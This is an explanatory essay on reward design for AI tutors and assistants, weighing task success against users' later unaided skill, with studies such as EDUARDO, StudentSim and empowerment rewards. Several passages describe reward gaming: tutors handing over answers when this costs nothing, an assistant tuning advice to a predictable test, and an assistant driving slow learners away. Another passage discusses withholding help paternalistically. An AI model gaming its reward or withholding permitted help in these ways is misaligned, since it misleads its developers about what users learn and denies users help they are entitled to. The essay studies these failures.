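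$$R = \begin{cases} \Delta \cdot \gamma & \text{if both gates pass and } \Delta > 0 \\ \Delta & \text{if both gates pass and } \Delta \le 0 \\ -0.2 & \text{if either gate fails} \end{cases}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount for length, which the researchers measure in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read and write. A message of up to 150 tokens has a factor of 1, and a longer one of $t$ tokens has this factor:

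$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{t - 150}{150}\right)^2}$$

The discount is the average of these factors over the tutor's messages, with longer messages given more weight. A second discount works the same way on the tutor's private reasoning, but applies only beyond the first 512 tokens per turn.

Suppose the student got 4 of its 16 solutions right before tutoring and 10 right afterwards. The gain is (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5. The tutor sent three messages of 100 tokens and one of 200, and kept its private reasoning short. The long message has a factor of 0.9, so the discount is:

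$$\gamma = \frac{300 \times 1 + 200 \times 0.9}{500} = 0.96$$

If the dialogue passes both gates, its reward is 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48. If the tutor had instead stated the answer in its long message, the dialogue would fail the handover gate and the reward would be −0.2, whether the student got 10 right or all 16.

A dialogue that passes both gates but teaches the student nothing scores 0, which is still higher than the score for a handover. However, a dialogue that passes can score lower than one that fails if tutoring makes the student much worse. For example, if the number of correct solutions falls from 8 to 4, a dialogue that passes both gates scores −0.25, slightly less than one that fails.

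The length discount discourages explanations less than the penalty in CollabLLM, which applies to every token. Here, adding a sentence of reasons doesn't lower the reward as long as the message stays under 150 tokens.

For each problem, the training algorithm compares 16 dialogues. If all 16 fail a gate, they all score −0.2 and the tutor learns nothing from comparing them, whereas the earlier tutor's adjustable penalty could still favour the dialogues in which the tutor told the student the most. A typical EDUARDO run has 25,600 dialogues, each followed by 16 test solutions, and takes 10 to 12 hours.

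### Removing one condition at a time

Macina, Kapur and Sachan tested each condition by training a tutor with about 4 billion parameters four times, once with the full method and three times with a different condition removed. In the version without a new problem, the student retried the original problem with the tutor's words still hidden and the gates still in place. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not used in the reward, judged handover in dialogues about 494 test problems.

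| Version | Gain on new problem | Dialogues with handover |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% |
| Without the new problem | 0.23 | 47% |
| Without masking | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) |

*The Assistance Dilemma* warns against relying on the 13%, which seems to suggest that masking makes handover worse. In that version, 27% of the tutor's turns ran over a length limit and reached the student as empty messages, and 40% of the dialogues stopped early. Messages that were empty or never sent couldn't reveal anything to the student.

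Removing the gates had the largest effect on handover. It also lowered Gemini's rating of the tutor's factual accuracy from 4.19 to 3.43 out of 5, but the student's gain barely changed, so the student's test score was a poor guide to the tutor's accuracy. This version removed both gates at once, so we can't tell how much of the extra handover came from removing the handover gate alone.

Handover also rose when the student retook the original problem, even with the gates in place. The mask does not remove an answer that the student has copied into its own message, and the student can reuse that answer on the original problem. The training judge probably missed some of these cases, and those dialogues would have earned full reward.

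The researchers trained each version once, with one random seed and one model size, so the ablation can't show how much the figures would vary between runs. A difference as large as that between 31% and 61% is unlikely to come from noise alone, but smaller ones might.

### A habit that costs nothing

The researchers explain the 61% by saying that "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned". Suppose a tutor guides the student in one dialogue and gives away the solution in another, and the gain is 0.24 both times. Without the gates, both dialogues get the same reward (ignoring length), so training doesn't favour either approach. The gates leave the first reward at 0.24 but lower the second to −0.2, so the tutor learns to give away the solution less often.

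This weakens the hope that testing users later on a new task is enough. Such a test can remove the advantage of handing over the answer without making it a disadvantage. A model that already hands over answers may then keep doing so, and many models do. Qwen3-14B, another model the researchers trained, handed over the solution in 98% of dialogues before training and 32% after training with the full method. Its gain on the new problem barely changed, from 0.19 to 0.21.

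The evidence that handing over the solution does not reduce the gain at all is less secure. The 95% confidence intervals for the gain, 0.21 to 0.29 with the full method and 0.20 to 0.27 without the gates, leave room for a small reduction. It is also unclear whether the 4-billion-parameter tutor learned to hand over solutions during training or already tended to do so. Before training, it handed over the solution in 17% of dialogues, but 70% of its turns reached the student empty.

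A larger doubt is that the student is a frozen model, which loses nothing when a tutor does its work because it wouldn't have improved with practice anyway. People can lose something, as in the Turkish school experiment, where pupils who had practised with GPT Base did worse in the exam than those who'd had only books and notes. If a reward came from human pupils' later exams, handing over answers might reduce it even without a gate. But the Othello players who asked for moves most often did no clearly worse afterwards than people who had never had the assistant. Whether a later test is enough may therefore depend on who takes it and what they would have practised otherwise.

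*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of AI tutors, says the most overlooked problem in training and evaluating them is the dependence on a believable simulated student. *StudentSim* (2026) similarly argues that when a language model is prompted to play the student, the reward is only as good as the role-play. EDUARDO partly avoids this problem because its student makes real mistakes, but they are a language model's mistakes, and a twelve-year-old's mistakes may need different help.

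### Whether the tutors got better

Training the largest EDUARDO tutor, with 27 billion parameters, modestly raised the student's gain on new problems, from 0.22 to 0.29. The gain is also a weak measure of teaching, because the earlier tutor's untrained base model still produced a gain of 0.14 even though it nearly always handed over the solution. The researchers conclude that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts.

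A control condition would show how much, for example by having the student work on the original problem alone for the same number of turns. Training doesn't need one, because it compares dialogues about the same problem, and any benefit they share cancels out. But without a control, the 0.29 can't be read as the amount the tutor taught.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan therefore base their claims about quality on outside benchmarks. In one, the tutor writes the next message in a conversation that a human teacher had led, and a scoring model compares it with what the teacher wrote. On the MathDial collection, the 27-billion-parameter tutor's message scored higher than the teacher's 89% of the time, up from 82% before training. On the Eedi collection, the rate fell from 84% to 82%. Zhang, Ross and colleagues, in *When Help is Unhelpful*, point out that this scoring model was trained to score guidance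 above giving away answers. It may therefore favour the style that the gates enforce, whether or not students learn more from it.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, TutorMoments, that measures whether a tutor's help suits the moment. Experienced teachers marked points in transcripts of real maths tutoring where the student needed support or was ready for harder thinking. A language model takes over as tutor at one of these points and continues with a simulated student. In 100 such continuations, the 27-billion-parameter EDUARDO tutor gave suitable support in 96% of the cases where the student needed it, up from 60% before training. It pushed for harder thinking in 44% of the cases where the student was ready for it, up from 31%.

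Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83% and 48% with the same brief instructions. With explicit instructions on when to support and when to challenge, it reached 92% on challenging students, while EDUARDO reached 67%. For a developer with access to a strong model, better instructions may help more than this training.

These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. In Zhang and colleagues' own test, which used a different simulated student and judge, Claude Opus 4.8 with brief instructions challenged students suitably in only 21% of cases. *TutorMoments* (2026), the research institute Ai2's announcement of the benchmark, cautions that the scores measure how tutors behave and not what students learn. The evaluation of EDUARDO involved no human learners and covered only maths.

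### More questions and fewer explanations

Some tutor rewards score good teaching directly. *PEARL* (2026), for example, uses a reward model that rates whole dialogues for correctness, teaching process and emotional support. EDUARDO's reward forbids certain things but doesn't name any teaching technique to use, so the researchers could look at which techniques the tutor adopted. They sorted the 27-billion-parameter tutor's actions into the 13 categories that Zhang and colleagues had developed. These are some of the shares before and after training, with the same brief instructions:

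| Tutor's action | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Asking guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to justify or explain | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining or solving together | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers or steps | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Praising, checking in or confirming answers | 1.7% | 2.0% |

In one conversation, the student had to decide which of two sequences was arithmetic. Katie's sequence added two each time and Tom's doubled. The untrained tutor explained the difference and told the student which box to tick, and the student replied "Okay." The trained tutor asked what the key difference was, and the student explained it.

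The gates should make the tutor explain less and supply fewer answers, and it did. The gates alone don't account for why it also asked for justification more often, because they would have allowed hints or analogies instead. Masking is a plausible reason, since a student's written justification remains in the test. But the tutor's instructions during training also said that students remember what they put into their own words, so the reward may have reinforced that advice more than it led the tutor to discover the technique.

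Guiding questions rose even more, by 18 percentage points compared with 13. Zhang and colleagues define these as leading questions that funnel the student towards a particular answer without demanding a justification. In another conversation, the trained tutor asked for the second term of a sequence, then for the rule, then what to do to 6 to get the third term. The tutor chose every step while the student did the calculations. Questions like these can amount to a recipe that the student fills in, and a test that requires the same method wouldn't reveal this.

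### Why the tutor stopped letting students work alone

Withdrawing support, a useful technique in which the tutor lets the student attempt or finish the work independently, fell to 0.0% of the tutor's actions. Models already did this rarely, and Ai2 reports that human tutors do it much more often.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan attribute the loss to the length of the training episode. The benefits of fading appear over several problems, but an EDUARDO dialogue covers only one before the test. Letting the student try a problem alone uses up part of a short conversation, and the reward doesn't count any independence that shows up later. Testing the student on one new problem extends the reward's horizon beyond the task at hand, but apparently not far enough to make fading worthwhile.

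This explanation fits the rest of the argument well, but it remains a hypothesis because the ablation didn't include a tutor trained over several problems. Longer episodes might also need a different student. A frozen model starts each dialogue with the same ability, so the tutor would have no lasting progress to respond to unless the designers carried the student's earlier work forward or used a student that could learn.

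## Rewards based on real people and longer periods

Real people, unlike EDUARDO's frozen student, can improve from one task to the next. Some benefits of good help, such as those of fading, appear only over several tasks, so a developer who wants to reward them has to follow people over time or simulate how they learn.

### An early test with people

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used people's own answers as the reward. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as a 31-year-old cook who wants to lose weight and become more flexible. The right choice depended on one of four concepts: the person's goal, a medical condition, safety, or how intense the exercise should be. On each question, a program chose one of four forms of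 help:

- no help
- an explanation alone, such as that pilates is good for flexibility
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation on request

The program learned by offline reinforcement learning, which uses records of past interactions instead of experimenting on people during training. To create the records, 142 people answered 33 questions each. On 24 of these, chance largely determined the form of help. The other nine were test questions without help. The reward for giving a form of help was:

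$$r = (1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda\, d$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the person answered that question correctly, and $d$ is 1 if they later got a test question on the same concept right without help. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 produced an accuracy policy, which was based only on the current answer. Setting it to 1 produced a learning policy. The learning policy also included rewards from later questions, multiplied by a discount factor of 0.99 for each question further ahead.

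Buçinca and colleagues trained separate policies for people with high and low "need for cognition", a measure of how inclined someone is to think hard when they don't have to. For the low group, the learning policy mostly gave explanations alone. The help button would have suited them badly, since they clicked it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% in the high group.

Two experiments then tested the policies on new people. In the first, with 316 people, the accuracy policy led to more correct decisions than always giving a recommendation and an explanation. With the accuracy policy, people in the high group got 75% right, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI alone. On the later test, the learning policy did better than the accuracy policy only in the low group, and it did no better than constant recommendations in either group.

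The second experiment had 964 people and more test questions. The accuracy policy again produced better decisions than the alternatives that did not adapt to the person or question, but the policies did not differ significantly overall on the later test. In one direct comparison, people in the low group who always got an explanation alone learned more than those who always got a recommendation with it, although they also followed more of the AI's bad advice.

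Buçinca and colleagues conclude that learning is harder to improve than accuracy. One reason is that the records contained much less information about learning, with 24 answers per person for accuracy but only six test answers after help. The explanations also stated facts about exercises without showing how to weigh one need against another. The second experiment had only 15 practice questions, down from 21, which left less time to learn.

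But the comparison somewhat favoured the accuracy policy, because the program knew whether the AI's recommendation was correct and could withhold bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and accuracy would also be harder to improve with a real assistant. "Later" meant later in the same session, which typically lasted about 14 minutes in the second experiment, so even this reward from real people did not cover a long period.

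### A coach that steps back

A more recent trial separated performance with help from performance alone more clearly. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a coach for drone racing in a flight simulator. The coach blends an expert program's controls with the pilot's and can shift the balance at any moment, from no help to full control. Its objective is how well the pilot would fly if the coach stopped helping now.

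Calculating that for every moment would take a lot of computation, so the researchers trained the coach on simulated pilots with a numerical skill level and rewarded increases in that level. In their model, beginners learn most from success, while skilled pilots learn more from failure than beginners do. The trained coach gave beginners more help, which is unsurprising because the model's assumptions already favour reducing help as skill grows. The researchers left the question of whether real pilots learn this way to the human trial.

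The trial had 33 participants, 11 with each of three coaches. Each participant flew two laps alone, trained for about 40 minutes, and then flew two more laps alone. One comparison coach reduced its help on a fixed schedule. The other was a copilot that intervened only as much as needed to keep the flight safe and on course.

| Coach | Reduction in lap time | Reduction in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
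| Trained to build independent skill | 27.9% | 3.52 |
| Fixed schedule of fading | 11.3% | 2.00 |
| Copilot | 6.2% | 1.11 |

The order is encouraging, but the evidence that the trained coach was better is weak. Wang and colleagues describe its gains over the other coaches as significant, yet the comparisons between groups had p-values from 0.09 to 0.16, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The significant results came from comparing the same pilots before and after training. Practice alone could explain part of that improvement, because no group trained without a coach. The final laps were also on the same course, minutes later, so they tested independence but not transfer.

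### Fading over five tasks

A small example shows why a reward has to cover several tasks to favour fading. Suppose a user repairs a similar spreadsheet every month for five months. The assistant is available for the first three and unavailable for the last two. It can list every click each time, give only a hint each time, or fade its help from clicks to headings to a hint. With invented success rates, the rewards are:

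| Help in months 1 to 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4, alone | 5, alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every click | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.45 |
| Clicks, headings, hint | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 3.95 |
| Only hints | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.70 |

Fading scores 0.10 lower than listing every click in the second month and 0.20 lower in the third, then 0.40 higher in each of the last two months. Its total over the five tasks is therefore 0.50 higher. A reward that scores each task separately is equal for both methods in the first month, when they are the same, and higher for listing every click in the second and third. Fading's gains come in the last two months, when the assistant gives no reply for such a reward to strengthen.

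Counting more tasks still favours recipes if the assistant remains available. Listing every click in all five months gives a sum of 4.75, while fading the help for three months and then listing every click again gives 4.45. As in the earlier calculation of how the horizon affects recipes, some of the later tasks have to be ones where the user can't ask again.

The later tasks also need enough weight in the reward. If each month counts half as much as the one before, fading loses 0.10 and gains only 0.075, so listing every click again earns the higher reward. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) analyses the same trade-off in a formal model, where an algorithm can either give help that suits what a person knows now or give them chances to learn that may help later.

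### When success comes weeks later

With real users, training has to use a score from the fifth month to judge replies from the first three. Deciding which earlier actions deserve credit for a later result is called credit assignment. If a user received forty replies about spreadsheets before repairing a spreadsheet alone, a simple method would reinforce all forty, including any that confused them. Buçinca and colleagues reduced this problem by using only one form of help for each concept between tests, but ordinary users ask about whatever they need.

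People also forget, and they get help elsewhere. In the earlier example, detecting a difference between success rates of 60% after an explanation and 50% after a recipe took about 385 people per group. Now suppose a third of users in both groups get help from a colleague and all succeed, while forgetting halves the explanation's benefit for the rest. The success rates become 70% and 66.7%, and detecting the difference takes about 3,050 people per group.

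Forgetting is partly a valid signal, because an explanation that nobody remembers has not produced lasting understanding. Outside help can bias the reward. If an assistant's replies are so confusing that users ask a colleague, the assistant may get credit for their later success. Treating a lack of further questions as success is also unreliable. A user who never asks about dollar signs again may have understood them, switched to another assistant, or given up on the spreadsheet.

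To tell these cases apart, a developer would need to know much more about what users do after a conversation. Someone who asks for a formula has not agreed to have their work followed for months, or to lose access to the assistant during a test. The developer could ask for consent, but the people who agree may be unusually keen to learn, and the reward would then fit them better than other users.

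Buçinca and colleagues warn that profiles of how people learn, with data on their skill or willingness to think, could lead to unfair treatment at work. They argue that users, not managers, should set the system's objectives, and that only the person using it should decide what it tracks. That would also let someone choose quick answers for their expense claims and teaching for the statistics they need to learn.

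### A simulator trained on real players

Researchers can train a simulator on existing records instead of following new users. In September 2026, *StudentSim* applied this approach to chess, English writing and maths. For chess, the researchers first trained a small language model on 100,000 records of 100 players on the website Lichess. They then made a separate copy for each of 30 players and trained it on 1,000 of that player's records.

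The resulting simulators chose the same move as the real player 51.5% of the time. GPT-5.4, a much larger OpenAI model instructed to play the student, matched the player's move 23.2% of the time, and Maia2, a program built to predict human chess moves, did so 45.4% of the time. But the simulators were given Maia2's list of likely moves as part of each player's description, and GPT-5.4 was not. Their large lead over GPT-5.4 therefore can't be attributed only to training on a player's records.

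The researchers also measured how often a simulator, after a tutor's guidance, replaced a mistake with the best move according to Stockfish, a strong chess program. The trained simulators did so 90.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 71.9% of the time. Lichess doesn't record tutors' guidance or players' responses to it, so language models wrote the guidance, and training taught the simulators to respond with Stockfish's move. The simulators imitate real players' mistakes, but nobody knows whether they respond to teaching as those players would. They also don't model how people retain or forget what they learn.

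Another difficulty is that most real people leave few records. In the collection of English essays, half the learners had written three or fewer. The researchers built their individual simulators for the most active learners, who averaged 92 essays. A simulator for an ordinary learner would have to rely much more on what learners have in common.

To train a chess tutor, the researchers used the general simulator, before it had specialised in any one player. The tutor sees a position and a real player's mistake and gives guidance, and the simulator chooses a new move. The reward starts from the improvement in Stockfish's evaluation, measured in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn:

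$$R = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{improvement}}{500}\right) \times \text{style} \times \text{board accuracy}$$

The formula caps the improvement at 1,500 centipawns in either direction. A move that is 500 centipawns better earns 0.76 before being multiplied by the other two factors, which lie between 0 and 1. Those factors reduce the reward if the guidance misdescribes the board or departs from the chosen teaching style, which in this experiment was Socratic (the tutor asks questions). But when guidance makes the move worse, the score is negative, so the same factors shrink the penalty.

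Eight competitive chess players then rated guidance from three tutors without knowing which was which. They made 74 sets of ratings:

| Tutor | Replies without a seriously misleading error | Teaching quality (1–5) | Fit to a student who prefers questions (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Reward from GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Reward from the trained simulator | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

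*StudentSim* attributes the better ratings to the trained simulator. But the GPT-5.4 reward had no factor for style or board accuracy, and the largest differences were in the two ratings those factors target. Teaching quality was only 0.23 higher than in the GPT-5.4 version. A fairer comparison would keep both factors and use GPT-5.4 as the student. The ratings support the reward as a whole but don't establish that a more realistic student produces a better tutor.

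This reward also tests the student on the position they have just discussed, so naming the best move would earn full marks for the move itself, and only the style factor discourages doing so. Training on real people's records therefore doesn't remove the advantage of giving the answer unless the test changes too.

### New ways to raise the score

A reward for later success can also favour behaviour that its designers did not want. Suppose the test a month later always moves the supplier's prices from the third column to the fourth. The assistant could add "if it stops working, change the 3 to a 4" to its recipe. Training would make the assistant more likely to write that sentence, even if it never saw the test, because users who read the sentence would score higher. To prevent this, the developer has to vary the kind of change and include cases where the method no longer applies.

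A learning reward can also favour people who learn quickly, because dropouts can inflate it as they can the result of a delayed test. Suppose five users improve by 40 points and five by 10, for an average of 25. If three of the slower learners leave, the average for the remaining seven is 31. An assistant could cause this just by being tiresome to people who need things repeated. Counting each person who leaves as a gain of zero lowers the average to 22 and removes the incentive, but it also penalises the assistant when people leave for unrelated reasons.

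Withholding help for too long is the opposite failure to handing over the answer. Suppose full help gives a user a 95% chance of finishing today's task and a 30% chance of doing a later one alone, while a vague hint gives 40% and 35%. A reward for later success alone favours the hint, which lowers the chance of success today by 55 percentage points and raises the later chance by 5. With Buçinca and colleagues' formula, the hint scores higher only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.92. Including today's success in the reward therefore protects users from needless struggle, but somebody has to decide how much weight to give it.

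### Rewarding control instead of learning

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, take a different approach that needs neither a later test nor knowledge of the user's goal. They aim to increase the user's empowerment, meaning how much the user's actions affect what happens next. For someone writing a program, they define it as:

$$\mathcal{E} = I(\text{what the user writes next};\ \text{the later text} \mid \text{the text so far})$$

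The symbol $I$ stands for mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one thing by knowing another. If a user is equally likely to choose any of eight options and each leads to a different result, the choice carries three bits of information about the result, because $2^3 = 8$. If all eight lead to the same result, the choice carries no information about it.

Calculating this for real programs is difficult, so Ellis and colleagues use a shortcut. When a language model can easily predict what the user will write next, the user's writing has little influence on the outcome, so the assistant should write that part and stop where the user has a real choice to make. For each training example, the researchers train the assistant to reproduce the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a probability above $2^{-\eta}$. With $\eta = 0.32$, the threshold is 80%. If each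 successive token had a 95% chance, the assistant would learn to write four tokens and stop, since $0.95^4$ is 81% and $0.95^5$ is 77%.

In simulated tests on 554 programming problems, another language model played the programmer. Training one of the assistants this way raised its success rate to more than double that of the strongest alternative. Eighteen people then tried an assistant trained with a much looser threshold, about 6%, and an untrained one limited to short suggestions. They preferred the trained assistant 78% of the time. It made fewer and shorter suggestions, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% of the untrained assistant's. They also deleted less of what they had accepted from the trained assistant.

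These results support the claim that an assistant can be more useful by leaving decisions to the user. They don't show that users learned anything, because nobody had to program alone afterwards. The definition of empowerment doesn't require understanding either. A user who presses one of eight unlabelled buttons at random has three bits of empowerment if each button produces a different result, even if they can't predict what any button will do.

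The shortcut can even remove the part that a user most needs to practise. The dollar signs in `$E$2:$G$50` are easy for a language model to predict, so an assistant trained this way would probably fill them in. But they are the whole problem for the user with the broken price column, who may not know what they do.

Measuring empowerment after removing the assistant would come closer to rewarding skill, since users could rely only on what they can do alone. But it would still give credit for producing different results without being able to predict them, and it would again require testing people without help.

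## When a recipe or an answer is the right help

Rewarding an assistant for users' unaided skill makes sense only if users benefit from having that skill. Often they don't, and then rewarding task success trains the assistant to do what they need. The more requests there are where users don't need the skill, the less the argument against rewarding task success matters.

### Cases where the answer is enough

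Someone who has to cancel a dead relative's phone contract will probably do it only once. The steps depend on the company's rules, so there is little to understand and almost nothing to reuse. They only need a list of which documents to send and where to send them.

In an emergency there is no time to explain the reasons, though they may matter. A person putting a tourniquet on a bleeding stranger needs to know where the strap goes and how tight to pull it, and the assistant can explain afterwards why it works.

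The accountant who has forgotten the F4 key already knows the explanation, and so does a programmer who can't recall the order of a function's arguments. The risk is that people's expertise doesn't always extend as far as they think, as Kieras's electronics experts found with the lamp.

Some people can't learn the skill. Someone with a failing memory may need the same instructions for the television every evening because they will have forgotten any explanation by morning. Others could learn but would rather not. A nurse who files one tax return a year may prefer to spend her time on something else, and it is common to pay for other people's skills.

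A person can also leave part of a job to a machine permanently, as most people have done with long division. This is safe if the machine is available whenever the job comes up and the person would notice a serious mistake. Most office workers could count on having the assistant for the price column, but they might not notice if an extra column had put stock figures in place of prices. They could catch this by comparing a few prices with the supplier's list each month, which takes much less learning than understanding cell references.

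Sometimes a list of steps is the best help available because experts can't put their reasons into words. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) asked people with no experience of maths tutoring to read short exchanges that ended with a child's mistake and write the tutor's next message. Some first received steps that expert tutors had described in interviews. Others received steps that GPT-4o had worked out from real exchanges and experts' replies to them. GPT-4o's steps brought the novices' replies closer to the experts' than the experts' own steps did.

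Each group had between 85 and 99 people. Everyone responded to five different exchanges, so one list of steps can help across varied cases if it leaves room for judgement. But the people who received steps got more than a bare recipe, because they also saw examples with notes on how two of the steps applied. The experiment didn't test whether they could tutor without the steps later.

### When an explanation pays for itself

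Suppose an explanation takes ten minutes longer than a recipe and saves four minutes on each later variation of the task. The user saves eight minutes over two variations and twelve over three, so the explanation saves time overall only if they do at least three.

That assumes the variations will come and that help is always available. A fuller rule is that an explanation is worth giving if:

$$p\,n\,\big[(1-f)\,s + f\,d\,L\big] > c$$

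Here $c$ is the extra time the explanation takes, $p$ is the chance that any variations come up, and $n$ is how many there will be if they do. When help is available, the explanation saves $s$ minutes per variation. Help is unavailable for a share $f$ of the variations, and in those cases the explanation lowers the user's chance of failing by $d$. Each failure loses the user $L$ minutes.

Suppose help is missing one time in ten, an explanation cuts the chance of failing alone from 80% to 30%, and a failure costs two hours. The average saving per variation is then 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 120 = 9.6 minutes. This is how many variations it takes for the explanation to pay:

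| Chance that variations come | Help always available | Help missing one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 3 | 2 |
| 50% | 6 | 3 |
| 10% | 26 | 11 |

The earlier cases fit this rule. The phone contract has no variations, so $n$ is zero. For the accountant and the person with a failing memory, $s$ and $d$ are close to zero. In an emergency, $c$ is very large because a minute during one matters far more than a minute later.

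A large enough $L$ can outweigh all of this. Even with only a 10% chance of a single variation, the explanation is worthwhile if failing alone would waste more than about 32 hours. A technician who looks after a hospital's backup generator alone at night should know how it works, even if the steps in the manual have never failed.

The figures of ten minutes spent to save four are invented, and the real ratio can be worse. On Kieras and Bovair's control panel, people would have needed about fifteen procedures to recover the time they spent on the explanation. But explanations can also be much shorter. If a single sentence takes half a minute to read and saves the same four minutes on the first variation, it saves time on average as long as the chance of meeting a variation is above one in eight. Under this rule, a lesson is often not worth the time, but a sentence of reasons still can be.

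### Solutions that teach

People can learn from complete solutions as well as from explanations, but the break-even rule counts only what explanations teach. How much of a solution to give is an old problem in research on teaching. In *The Assistance Dilemma And Discovery Learning*, McLaren quotes Koedinger and Aleven's 2007 question about how a learning environment should balance giving and withholding help so that students learn the most. They called this the assistance dilemma, and *The Assistance Dilemma*, the 2026 paper on training tutors, takes its name from it. Help gets a struggling student moving and makes the work quicker and more accurate, but with too much help the tutor does the work. Withholding help makes students produce solutions themselves and draw on what they already know, though they stay stuck if they get too little.

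Koedinger and Aleven didn't expect either side of this argument to win. In a passage quoted in LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, they say that the best level of help depends on the teaching goal and on what the student already knows relative to it.

Beginners often learn more by studying solved problems than by trying to solve the problems themselves. Researchers call this the worked-example effect, and *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma* reports that many studies support it, particularly for students with little prior knowledge. The usual explanation is that studying a worked example uses less of the student's limited mental resources. A beginner fixing a broken lookup formula has to keep track of the goal, the error and their last attempt, which leaves little attention for noticing how references behave. With a solved formula, they can concentrate on why each dollar sign is there.

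The advantage of worked examples can reverse as learners gain expertise. *Generalizing the Assistance Formula*, by Pavlik and Koedinger, draws on a 2001 paper by Kalyuga and colleagues, *When problem solving is superior to studying worked examples*. Someone who can already do most of the steps gains little from reading them and more from practising. But the reversal doesn't appear in every experiment. *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma* compared several kinds of material and didn't find that they worked differently for students with more and less prior knowledge. A developer therefore shouldn't expect a clear point at which solutions stop helping.

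A flat ban on giving solutions would deprive beginners of worked examples, which help them most, and leave them with guiding questions they don't know enough to answer. The gates in EDUARDO avoid this by letting the tutor demonstrate the method on a different problem. An assistant could do the same with the spreadsheet by showing the solved exchange-rate sheet and leaving the price column to the user.

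The worked-example effect depends on students studying the solution, so these findings don't justify giving everyone the answer. A user who pastes in a formula and closes the sheet hasn't studied anything. VanLehn and colleagues (2007) describe a study by Wood and Middleton in which tutors taught young children to assemble a puzzle. The children learned most from tutors who gave them just enough information for the next move. Three tutors mostly demonstrated the whole assembly and then asked the child to repeat it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". A small child probably can't remember that many moves, whereas a written solution stays on the page. So an assistant that gives a beginner a full solution also has to give them a reason and a chance to work through it.

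### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and behaviour the company intends for Claude, says people can acceptably rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. Anthropic treats the case differently if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on Claude isn't in their interest.

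This standard can affect training as well as instructions. Anthropic says Claude uses the constitution to create training data, including rankings of possible responses. For someone who wants to become a programmer, such a ranking could put an explanation above bare code even if both make the program work. A reward for task success alone would score the two equally. But the ranking would rest on a model's prediction of what the person will need, since nobody checks what that person can do later.

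OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies more on defaults that users can change. Partly to avoid paternalism, OpenAI gives as many of its instructions as possible the lowest level of authority, so that even the context of a request can override them. Its example of why defaults are necessary is a request for code, which a model could answer with a detailed explanation or with code that simply runs. The model should also infer what people want from what they send. Someone who pastes in an error message probably wants an explanation, while someone who pastes in code with failing tests probably wants a fix. OpenAI tells its models to assume that users have a weak preference for self-actualisation, but this assumption can't override instructions.

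The Model Spec also includes a case where the model should refuse to give a solution. A developer has set it up as a tutor for a 14- or 15-year-old and told it to give hints, but the student orders it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. OpenAI wants the model to keep guiding the student because a developer's instructions outrank a user's. But written guidelines can fail if training rewards the opposite behaviour. A similar instruction failed with the maths tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained without a penalty. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents intend.

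Study modes let users choose which kind of help they get. Peters reports in *ChatGPT's new AI study mode won't just give you the answer* that OpenAI's version works through problems step by step, with interactive prompts and quizzes. Someone revising for an exam can use it, and someone who just wants the formula can stay in the ordinary chat. This solves the problem for people who know which kind of help they need and remember to ask for it, but those who never think about it get the default.

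### The charge of paternalism

An adult who asks for a spreadsheet formula and gets a lesson has reason to be annoyed. The assistant has decided how they should spend the next ten minutes without knowing about their deadline or whether they will ever open the spreadsheet again. Anthropic's constitution calls paternalism and moralising disrespectful.

The usual reply is that people misjudge what they will need. There is good evidence that they misjudge how much they have learned, as the pupils with unrestricted answers did in the Turkish school. McLaren adds that learners may lack the skill or motivation to decide when to use the available help.

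But this evidence comes mostly from people whose goal was to learn. A pupil who copies answers undermines a goal that the pupil, or at least the school, already has. An office worker who copies a formula may have no such goal. People can misjudge how much they have learned without misjudging whether learning is worth their time, and they usually know more than the assistant about whether it is.

The assistant may know something about the task that the user doesn't, such as how the formula will go wrong if the supplier adds a column. It can give the user the formula, mention this, and offer to show how to adjust it. It is hard to see this as paternalism, since it takes a few seconds and leaves the user to make an informed decision. Anthropic already asks Claude to do something similar in programming, by pointing out other bugs it notices without necessarily fixing them.

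Refusing to give the answer is much harder to defend with an adult than with a child, unless the adult asked for that or signed up for a course that works that way. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 because teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. Those principles are about safety, but the same reasoning supports firmer limits on doing a pupil's homework.

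A person's own wishes can also conflict. Someone might turn on study mode on Sunday and demand the answer on Thursday night. Study mode won't restrain them much if they can leave it with one click, but preventing them from leaving could make them miss a real deadline. Reminding them why they turned it on and then letting them leave seems a reasonable compromise.

### Whether a model can tell who needs what

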